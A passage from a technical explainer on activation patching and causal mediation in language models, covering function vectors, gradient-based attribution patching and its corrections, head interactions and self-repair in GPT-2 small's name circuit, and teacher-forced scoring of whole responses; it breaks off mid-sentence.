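Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used a sweep to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a new word. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last position over prompts of this kind that the model answered correctly. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and patched in one head's average output. The head's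 score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer, which is a PIE measured in raw probability.

They averaged each head's score over many tasks. This favours heads that help with tasks in general, and a head that matters for only one of them gets a low score. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the top 10 and added up the heads' average outputs for a given task, after the output matrix. They call the sum a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 9 made the model perform the task, often without any examples:

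| GPT-J | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| With the average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| With the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The average residual stream contains the output of every head and feed-forward layer up to that point, but a vector built from heads selected by their measured effect was much more effective.

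Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether function-vector heads are more important than induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. They scored the heads of 12 models on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. In seven models, the top 2% by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. But heads in one group usually scored high on the other measure too, so removing induction heads also removed some that help carry information about the task.

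Yin and Steinhardt replaced induction heads with their average output while keeping the top function-vector heads intact. This reduced accuracy about as little as replacing random heads did, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Replacing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. However, an older measure of in-context learning, which compares the model's loss early and late in a long text, fell more when they removed induction heads than when they removed function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. They also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, but they saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

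Other work limits conclusions about what these vectors encode. *Causality ≠ Invariance* extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly orthogonal. The heads that represent a concept consistently across formats were largely different from the heads that produce the function vectors. Todd and colleagues had found that a function vector from one prompt template still worked in 20 others, with an average accuracy of 40% when the prompts contained no examples. The two results are compatible because a vector can trigger a task in a new format without resembling the vector the model would compute in that format.

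### Counting the runs

Consider a model with 64 layers of 64 heads, or 4,096 in total, and 100 prompt pairs. Patching every head at one position in both directions takes 2 × 4,096 × 100 = 819,200 patched runs, plus 200 unpatched ones:

| Measurement | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time at 10 forward passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE only, one position | 409,800 | 0 | 11 hours |
| PIE and TIE, one position | 819,400 | 0 | 23 hours |
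| PIE and TIE, 20 positions separately | 16,384,200 | 0 | 19 days |
| Both estimated from gradients | 200 | 200 | 1 minute |

The speed is invented, and the last row assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. The times also don't include the savings from restarting at the patched layer. Researchers often have enough compute for an exact sweep over heads at one position, and then they have no reason to use estimates. Exact sweeps become less practical with many positions or smaller components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

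### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a linear approximation. Let z be a head's output on the counterfactual prompt, and δ the clean output minus z. Let Y(z) be the outcome on the counterfactual prompt as a function of this one vector, with everything downstream responding as usual. The exact effect of denoising is then

PIE = Y(z + δ) − Y(z)

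A Taylor expansion writes this difference as a series:

PIE = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the outcome in each direction of z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as z moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so the estimate is g · δ. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to every head output at every position, so two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every head.

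The estimate of the TIE uses the same δ but takes the gradient from the clean run. If the two estimates differ, the gradient differs between the prompts, which is one sign that the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models with up to 12 billion parameters, measuring the TIE in log-probability. It needed clearly fewer runs to find the components with the largest true effects than patching in random order or patching groups of components together. When averaging over many pairs, they took the absolute value of each estimate first. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half therefore gets a high score, although its average effect is zero. This is useful for finding heads, but the result no longer estimates the average TIE.

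### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A linear estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is very different from the slope along the rest of the path, which is common in attention. Suppose a later head attends to two positions, and the first one's score is higher by 6. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. If a patch lowers the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of 0.498. But the slope of the softmax at a difference of 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is 0.015. For the reverse patch, which raises the difference from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

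Small errors also matter when a head has opposing effects. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later head that compensates, so its true total effect is 0.2. If the linear approximation overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

In both cases, a head with a real effect can rank near the bottom. This is worse than overestimating a head's effect, because researchers usually then check the top-ranked heads with exact patching and would discover the error.

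Kramár and colleagues propose a fix for each problem and call the combined method AtP\*. For saturation, they recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, which gives the exact change in the attention weights, and use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On attention components, this fix removed most cases in which the estimate had missed a large effect.

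This fix applies to patches of queries and keys, but not to patches of head outputs. An S-Inhibition Head in GPT-2 small acts by changing the queries of the Name Movers in later layers. If the Name Movers' attention is saturated, the estimate for the S-Inhibition Head's output still uses the gradient from the flat part of the softmax, because AtP\* does not recompute the softmax for that patch.

The second fix, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the head with opposing effects is in a model with 12 layers. Blocking the compensating head's layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The formula divides the sum by one less than the number of layers, so the score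 is 2.2/11 = 0.2. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the score is now high enough for a researcher to notice the head.

GradDrop takes more compute, with 64 backward passes per prompt pair in the 64-layer model unless the code reuses intermediate results. It also discards the sign of each effect, so it can't show whether a head helps or hurts. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helps less when averaging over many pairs, because effects tend to cancel only on particular prompts. For attention components, they recommend the full AtP\* on a single pair but only the softmax fix on a larger set.

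### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the next term of the Taylor series, so that the estimate becomes

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H would be far too large to compute for a whole model, but the formula uses only its product with δ. The code computes the gradient g, forms the number g · δ, and differentiates it with respect to z, treating δ as fixed. The result is the vector Hδ, and its dot product with δ gives the missing term. In the reported measurements, this took almost three times as long as attribution patching.

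One head in GPT-2 small illustrates the benefit. On 50 prompts of the Mary and John type, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect:

| Measurement of L4H11 | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With the second-order term | 0.404 | 12 |

A researcher who used attribution patching to select 20 heads would have missed this one. With the correction, the head is among the 20, but the method still recovers only about half of its effect.

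The second-order term also can't correct for strong saturation. In the softmax example, it raises the estimated change from 0.015 to 0.059, when the true change is 0.498. If the estimate starts from the other end, where the difference is 0, the term adds nothing because the curve has no curvature there. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the path from z to z + δ into several steps and recompute both terms at each step. With five steps, the estimate for the softmax example is 0.488.

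They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. Their error measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects and divides the average error on them by the range of true effects across heads. Five of the combinations show how much the results vary:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
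| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, on Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error because the patch moved the head outputs too far for a second-order approximation to hold. On the five factual-recall combinations, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64%, so the estimates there are a poor substitute for exact effects.

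The amount of compute also depends on what the code puts into δ. Zhang and Wang describe handling all heads together, with two backward passes per prompt. The result for one head then includes terms for its interaction with every other head whose change is in δ, which patching that head alone would not produce. Leaving these terms out requires a separate product for each head, which takes more compute than patching the head exactly.

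Zhang and Wang also derive a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For L4H11 it is 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half scored above this threshold, but only 36% of the components above it had errors that large. Computing the score requires the same product as the correction, so using it to decide which heads to correct saves little computation. It is more useful for choosing which heads to patch exactly.

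### Combining estimates with exact patches

For the model with 4,096 heads, a sensible compromise is to estimate every effect, then patch the 50 heads with the largest estimates exactly. Patching them in both directions over 100 pairs takes 10,000 runs, or about 17 minutes at the speed assumed above. This gives exact PIE and TIE values for those heads on these prompts. The estimates may have wrongly ranked other heads low, so some runs should go to heads outside the top 50. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put an upper limit on the size of any effect they have missed.

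Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to improve the other estimates as well. They noticed that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same component in the same way on every prompt of a task. If exact patches on a few prompts show that the estimate for a head is on average 0.3 too low, one can add 0.3 to its average estimate on the other prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the prompts under analysis. Using the average of the few exact measurements alone gave errors 6 to 15 times as large.

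The exact patches needed to learn these corrections also take computation. Zhang and colleagues project that within a few thousand prompts the method will have saved more computation than these patches used, so with 100 pairs it is probably better to use the computation to patch the most important heads exactly.

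## How a head's effect depends on the rest of the model

Denoising and noising both swap a head's clean and counterfactual outputs, but the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual prompt in denoising and on the clean prompt in noising. Many heads have very different effects in the two settings. For example, one head in GPT-2 small has the second-highest PIE of all 144 heads but the third-lowest TIE.

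### The extra term in the TIE

Since the interaction is TIE − PIE, the TIE equals the PIE plus the interaction. Written out in terms of the four runs,

interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

The interaction arises only when the head and the rest of the model both change. The TIE includes all of it in the head's effect, while the PIE excludes it.

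Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the two extremes with logic gates. Suppose two heads both produce the right output on the clean prompt and the wrong one on the counterfactual prompt. The outcome is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Patching one of the heads gives:

| | Either head suffices (OR) | Both heads necessary (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run | 0 | 0 |
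| Counterfactual run, one head denoised | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, one head noised | 1 | 0 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 |
| TIE | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The other head gets the same scores. If either head is sufficient, noising one at a time detects neither, because the other still produces the right answer. If both are necessary, denoising one at a time detects neither. Adding up the scores doesn't give the total effect, which is 1, because the two PIEs sum to either 0 or 2, as do the two TIEs. Pearl's patient is an example of the AND case, since the drug works only in combination with aspirin.

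AND structures also arise when one component feeds another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron disrupts the answer. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer. The neuron's clean output already reflects earlier computation on the clean prompt, so a late component can have a high PIE because of what earlier components computed.

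### A route around every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the interaction to the bypass, the route around a head through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. If the bypass carries the vector r and the head outputs h, later layers receive only r + h, so the outcome is a function of that sum. The four runs evaluate this function at each combination of clean and counterfactual values of r and h. If the function is curved, the effect of changing h depends on r.

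An earlier head that influences both h and r is called a recanting witness, because in a patched run the later layers receive signals that reflect two different outputs of that head. Patching can measure the result of combining these signals, but that result depends on what the bypass carries, so it doesn't give a single effect "through the head".

The size of the interaction has an exact formula. Let δ_M be the change in the head output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram with these two vectors as sides, and

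interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature on the parallelogram)

Suppose the stream is one-dimensional and starts at 0, the outcome is its square, the head adds 1 and the bypass adds 3. The second derivative of a square is 2, so the formula gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Computing the interaction directly from the four outcomes also gives 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6. If the outcome were linear, the interaction would be zero, however large the two changes were.

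For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched vector gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the vector's distance from its clean value.

### Where PIE and TIE agree

They then ranked all the heads by average PIE and by average TIE, which they call the natural indirect effect, and compared the rankings. They patched every head exactly instead of estimating effects from gradients. These are the rank correlations in GPT-2 small, where 1 means identical rankings:

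| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

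Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. This explanation also fits the nearly additive head effects that Vig and colleagues found after changing a single pronoun. But similar wording doesn't guarantee agreement. In the year task, the prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the counterfactual replaces only the "32" with "01". Agreement depends on how far a change moves the model's internal vectors and how nonlinear the later computation is.

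The rankings may also disagree less about important heads than the low correlations suggest. A rank correlation counts every head equally, so it can be low just because the rankings order hundreds of nearly irrelevant heads differently. Scores for individual heads are more informative.

A method for finding circuits can do well on artificial models without being able to handle interactions. Researchers test such methods on transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from small programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add up.

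### Tracing direct routes through a circuit

The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John is the best place to check what interactions mean, because Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of its 26 heads without relying on PIE or TIE alone. Their main tool was path patching, which changes what a head sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. To measure a head's direct route to the logits, they proceeded as follows:

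1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again with this head's counterfactual output, holding all other heads at their stored clean outputs. The feed-forward layers and layer normalisation respond as usual.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

To measure the effect along the route from one head to another, they recorded the query, key or value that the receiving head computed in step 2. They then inserted it into a fresh run on the clean prompt and recomputed everything after it.

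Working backwards from the logits, "Interpretability in the Wild" first identified the Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers, then the S-Inhibition Heads. Further back, it found the Duplicate Token Heads, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads. At the word after the first "John", Previous Token Heads record that the preceding word was "John". Induction Heads at the second "John" match this record, which gives them the position of the first "John".

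The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly pass on this position rather than the name. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Their version corresponds to Pearl's path-specific effect, with the input held at its reference value on all other paths.

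Another way to measure a head's direct contribution comes from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix, with the scale of layer normalisation held fixed, to get the amount it adds to the right token's logit. This is a third meaning of "direct effect", besides the two from the first section. The quantities compare as follows:

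| Quantity | What the researcher changes | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's pure direct effect | the prompt | everything except the head under study, which keeps its counterfactual output |
| Direct effect in Wang and colleagues | one head output | feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, but no other head |
| Direct effect in Rushing and Nanda | one head output | nothing after the head |
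| PIE and TIE | one head output | everything after the head |

For an S-Inhibition Head, for example, Pearl's direct effect includes everything the Name Movers do with information that reached them by other routes.

### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any. Ablating a head means overwriting its output to remove the information under study. Here, they replaced it with the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads were now promoting "Mary", and they called eight of these Backup Name Movers. They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

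Compensation also occurs without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. On prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced an attention layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer's logit. Later feed-forward layers, which normally lowered that logit, lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in these experiments at about 70% of the lost contribution.

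Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in single heads and on ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average. On individual tokens, self-repair ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, so the model sometimes did better without the head.

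The final layer normalisation causes some of this repair, even if no other component takes over the head's function. It divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2% when the head is removed. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

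The same rescaling matters less for a logit difference. If the difference is 3.5 and the head contributes 0.5, rescaling raises the remaining 3.0 to 3.06, restoring 0.06 instead of 0.29.

Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation, though which ones differs between prompts. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect at more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most.

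Later components also counteract earlier ones even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Their interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of this correction depending on what the previous layer contributed. Ablating a head in such a model could therefore weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. The effect is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup behaviour there. Experiments on GPT-2 may also understate how much compensation to expect in other models.

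### Two kinds of redundancy

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* uses a story about children throwing rocks to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Backup heads are like Billy's rock in the second case. The 2024 paper notes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. It also notes that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected.

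The difference determines which experiments can find a redundant head. Denoising finds both heads in the overdetermined case, as the OR column above shows. A preempted backup is harder to find. Suppose it produces nothing on the clean prompt as long as the main head is working:

| Head | PIE | TIE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Preempted backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup head outputs nothing in the clean run, so inserting its clean output into the counterfactual run has no effect. Removing the head from the clean run has no effect either. The head shows an effect only if the researcher ablates the main head first.

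### PIE and TIE across the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names as the counterfactual. These are some of the results, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Group | PIE | Interaction | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
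| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L10H2 | Backup Name Mover | 0.126 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 11 | 29 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
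| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Inserting the clean output of L9H9 into the counterfactual run multiplies the probability ratio of "Mary" to "John" by about 13. Removing that output from the clean run (noising) divides the ratio by only 1.3. Noising alone would make L9H9 look like a minor head and L9H6 like one of the most harmful in the model, although path patching shows that both push directly towards "Mary".

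The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads have the opposite pattern, with a PIE near zero and a substantial TIE. Their outputs help the model avoid the repeated name, but the counterfactual prompt repeats no name. Even if later heads respond to the inserted signal, they can only copy the names Alice, Bob and Charlie from that prompt, and copying those does little to favour "Mary" over "John". All nine of these heads are in the top 26 by TIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE.

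The Negative Name Movers have a negative PIE and a positive interaction, so they do somewhat less harm on the clean prompt than on the counterfactual one.

### Patching several heads at once

The interaction in this table is between one head and everything around it. To learn which other heads are responsible, a researcher has to patch heads together. For two heads A and B noised in the same run,

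joint loss = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is positive when each head matters more once the other is gone, as when they back each other up, and negative when each matters less, as when they form a chain. These signs are the reverse of those for the logic gates. For example, if either of two heads suffices, each has a TIE of 0 but the joint loss is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

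Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition Head and one Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head. Every cross-interaction was negative, as expected for heads in a chain. For L8H6 and L5H5 the interaction was −0.503, so noising both lowers the logit difference by about 1.79 instead of 2.30, the sum of their separate effects.

Four of the eight backup heads resemble Name Movers in what they attend to and copy. Ablating the Name Movers changed the TIE of three of these four, including L10H10, by at most 0.02, even though all four have negative interactions, which could suggest that they stand in for the Name Movers. The TIE rose much more for two other backup heads, from 0.05 to 0.31 for L10H2, whose own interaction is small, and from −0.36 to +0.24 for L11H2. These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected backup heads by their direct effect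 after the ablation and didn't require that it had increased.

The largest reported change was in L10H7, a Negative Name Mover. Its TIE rose by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, when the Name Movers were removed. Much of what looks like replacement may therefore be suppression ending, the mechanism Rushing and Nanda found in neurons.

Interactions between large groups of heads can reverse a group's effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51, or −2.52 before rounding. The 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the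 model towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so ablating them too restores about 1.08 of the lost logit difference.

The drop in performance when a head is removed is a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, and it passed the stricter test when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference.

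### Interactions that come from the scale

Interaction is a difference of differences, so it depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose the model has only two possible answers. The clean head output adds 2 to the logit difference, and the clean version of everything else adds another 2, each regardless of the other. On the logit scale the interaction is zero. The probability of the right answer looks different, depending on where the model starts:

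| Logit difference on the counterfactual prompt | Probability: neither clean / one clean / both clean | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 / 0.12 / 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0.12 / 0.50 / 0.88 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.88 / 0.98 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

On the probability scale, the same head seems to need the rest of the model in the first row and to be partly redundant in the last. Heimersheim and Nanda write that most patching effects add up on the logit scale, which is a good reason to measure interactions there. The circuit's S-Inhibition Heads, for example, carry both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately, the logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, with no interaction term, where +1 stands for an original signal and −1 for a reversed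 one.

Rescaling can't remove every interaction. If a patch raises the outcome on one prompt of a pair and lowers it on the other, it does so on any scale that preserves the order of outcomes. The same holds if it has an effect on one prompt and none on the other, as with the logic gates. The opposite signs of the average PIE and TIE for L9H6 suggest such a reversal, but only the values for single pairs can confirm it, because the averages can have opposite signs even when the two effects have the same sign in every pair. The large interactions in GPT-2 small are already on the logit scale, so a poor choice of scale doesn't explain them.

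### Finding interactions in practice

Choosing very similar prompts can make interactions small, but perhaps only because the contrast doesn't involve the heads that depend on others. When the two names are exchanged, the PIE and TIE rankings of GPT-2 small's heads nearly agree, but all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by TIE. Using only the PIE also removes the interaction from the score, but it misses most of the chain that leads to the Name Movers.

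Reporting both PIE and TIE is the better default because it reveals heads that matter in either direction, which covers both logic gates. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends testing in both directions for this reason. Doing so can still miss preempted backups. To look for them, a researcher can ablate the most important heads from the first sweep and repeat the sweep on the altered model. In a model with 4,096 heads, this takes another 4,096 patched runs per prompt pair for the TIE, whereas testing every pair of heads would take about 8.4 million. The second sweep can find backups only for the ablated heads, so it is worth trying more than one group.

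Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the interaction as information about the mechanism rather than try to eliminate it. In GPT-2 small, its sign is mostly consistent within each group of heads. But the S-Inhibition Heads and the Negative Name Movers both have mostly positive interactions, even though the first group helps performance and the second hurts it. A negative interaction also didn't identify which backup heads respond to the loss of the Name Movers. They could check these patterns only because earlier researchers had worked out what the heads do. In a less familiar model, a large interaction is a good reason to patch that head together with others, but it doesn't identify the head's role.

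## Scoring a whole response with its tokens held fixed

Many behaviours that researchers want to explain, such as answering in verse, flattering the user or refusing a request, take more than one token, and no single token represents them. The simplest way to study them is to keep the patching experiment the same but use as the outcome the log-probability of a complete response that the researcher chooses in advance.

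### Adding up token log-probabilities

By the chain rule, the log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token:

log P(response | prompt) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Teacher forcing gives all these terms in one forward pass. The researcher feeds the model the prompt followed by the response and reads each response token's probability at the position just before it. As with a single token, the result has no sampling error.

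Suppose the prompt asks for a prose answer to "What is time?", and the response to score is the opening of a poem, "River without end". The patch inserts one head's output from a prompt that asks for verse. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.001 | 0.008 | +2.08 |
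| without | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |
| end | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| Whole phrase | 0.000008 | 0.0002 | +3.22 |

The patch makes the phrase 25 times as likely. The 3.22 is the head's PIE on the log-probability of this response if the verse prompt is the clean prompt and the prose prompt is the counterfactual one.

Even short answers can need to be scored as a whole. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) studies how vision-language models read values off bar charts. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the answers 20 and 25 have the same first token, so an outcome based on that token can't be used to distinguish them. Niu and colleagues therefore compare the summed log-probabilities of the two complete answers. For answers like 12 and 120, the score should also include the token that ends the response. Otherwise the probability of "12" includes the probability of every number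 that begins with those digits.

### What the fixed tokens block

Teacher forcing sets every token to a chosen value. In the causal graph of text generation, this removes the arrow from each next-token distribution to the next token. A patch therefore can't change the tokens, so the measurement excludes any effect the patch would have by changing what the model writes.

Suppose the patch raises the probability of opening with "O" from 1% to 60%, and the model then continues in verse. The effect on the generated text is large, but the log-probability of "River without end" doesn't include it. Scoring a prose response as well recovers part of the effect. If the prose response begins with "Time" and the patch lowers the probability of that word from 90% to 30%, the log-probability of the prose response falls by 1.10, and the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities rises by the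 same amount.

Fixed tokens can also make a patch look more effective than it is. The second and third rows of the table describe what the model does after writing "River", but even with the patch it would write "River" less than 1% of the time. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) points out that a model can give a particular truthful answer a higher probability than a particular false one and still write neither, because both are very unlikely.

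Although the response's tokens are fixed, a head can still affect the probability of the third token by changing the vectors that the model computes at the first two. Patching only at the prompt's positions would miss any heads that act mainly while the model is writing, by attending from each new token back to the word "verse" in the prompt. To include them, the researcher can run the clean prompt followed by the same response and store the head's output at every position. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the positions line up to the end, which would not be true if the model wrote a different response to each prompt.

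One fixed response is also only a sample of what the model might generate. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes two ways to handle answers of several tokens, neither of which has the patched model generate its own text. The first fixes the correct earlier tokens and compares the patched and unpatched distributions at each step. The second averages this comparison over all the texts that the unpatched model could generate. Sun uses the first for addition problems because the average takes too much computation for long answers. For open-ended responses, scoring several samples from the unpatched model approximates the second.

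### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use teacher forcing to find heads for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it generates text in order to change its behaviour. Their prompt pairs differ in a single token:

| Task | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
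| Verse | Respond in verse. What is truth? | Respond in prose. What is truth? |
| Sycophancy | A haiku, followed by "I hate this haiku" and a request for a critique | The same text with "love" instead of "hate" |
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a bomb | Instructions to plant a flower |

They call the clean prompt "contrasting" and the counterfactual one "original". For each task they built 50 pairs and let the model answer both prompts in about 128 tokens, always taking the most probable token. Each pair therefore comes with two responses, such as a verse answer and a prose answer to the same question. They then run the model on the prose prompt with one head's output from the verse prompt, and compute

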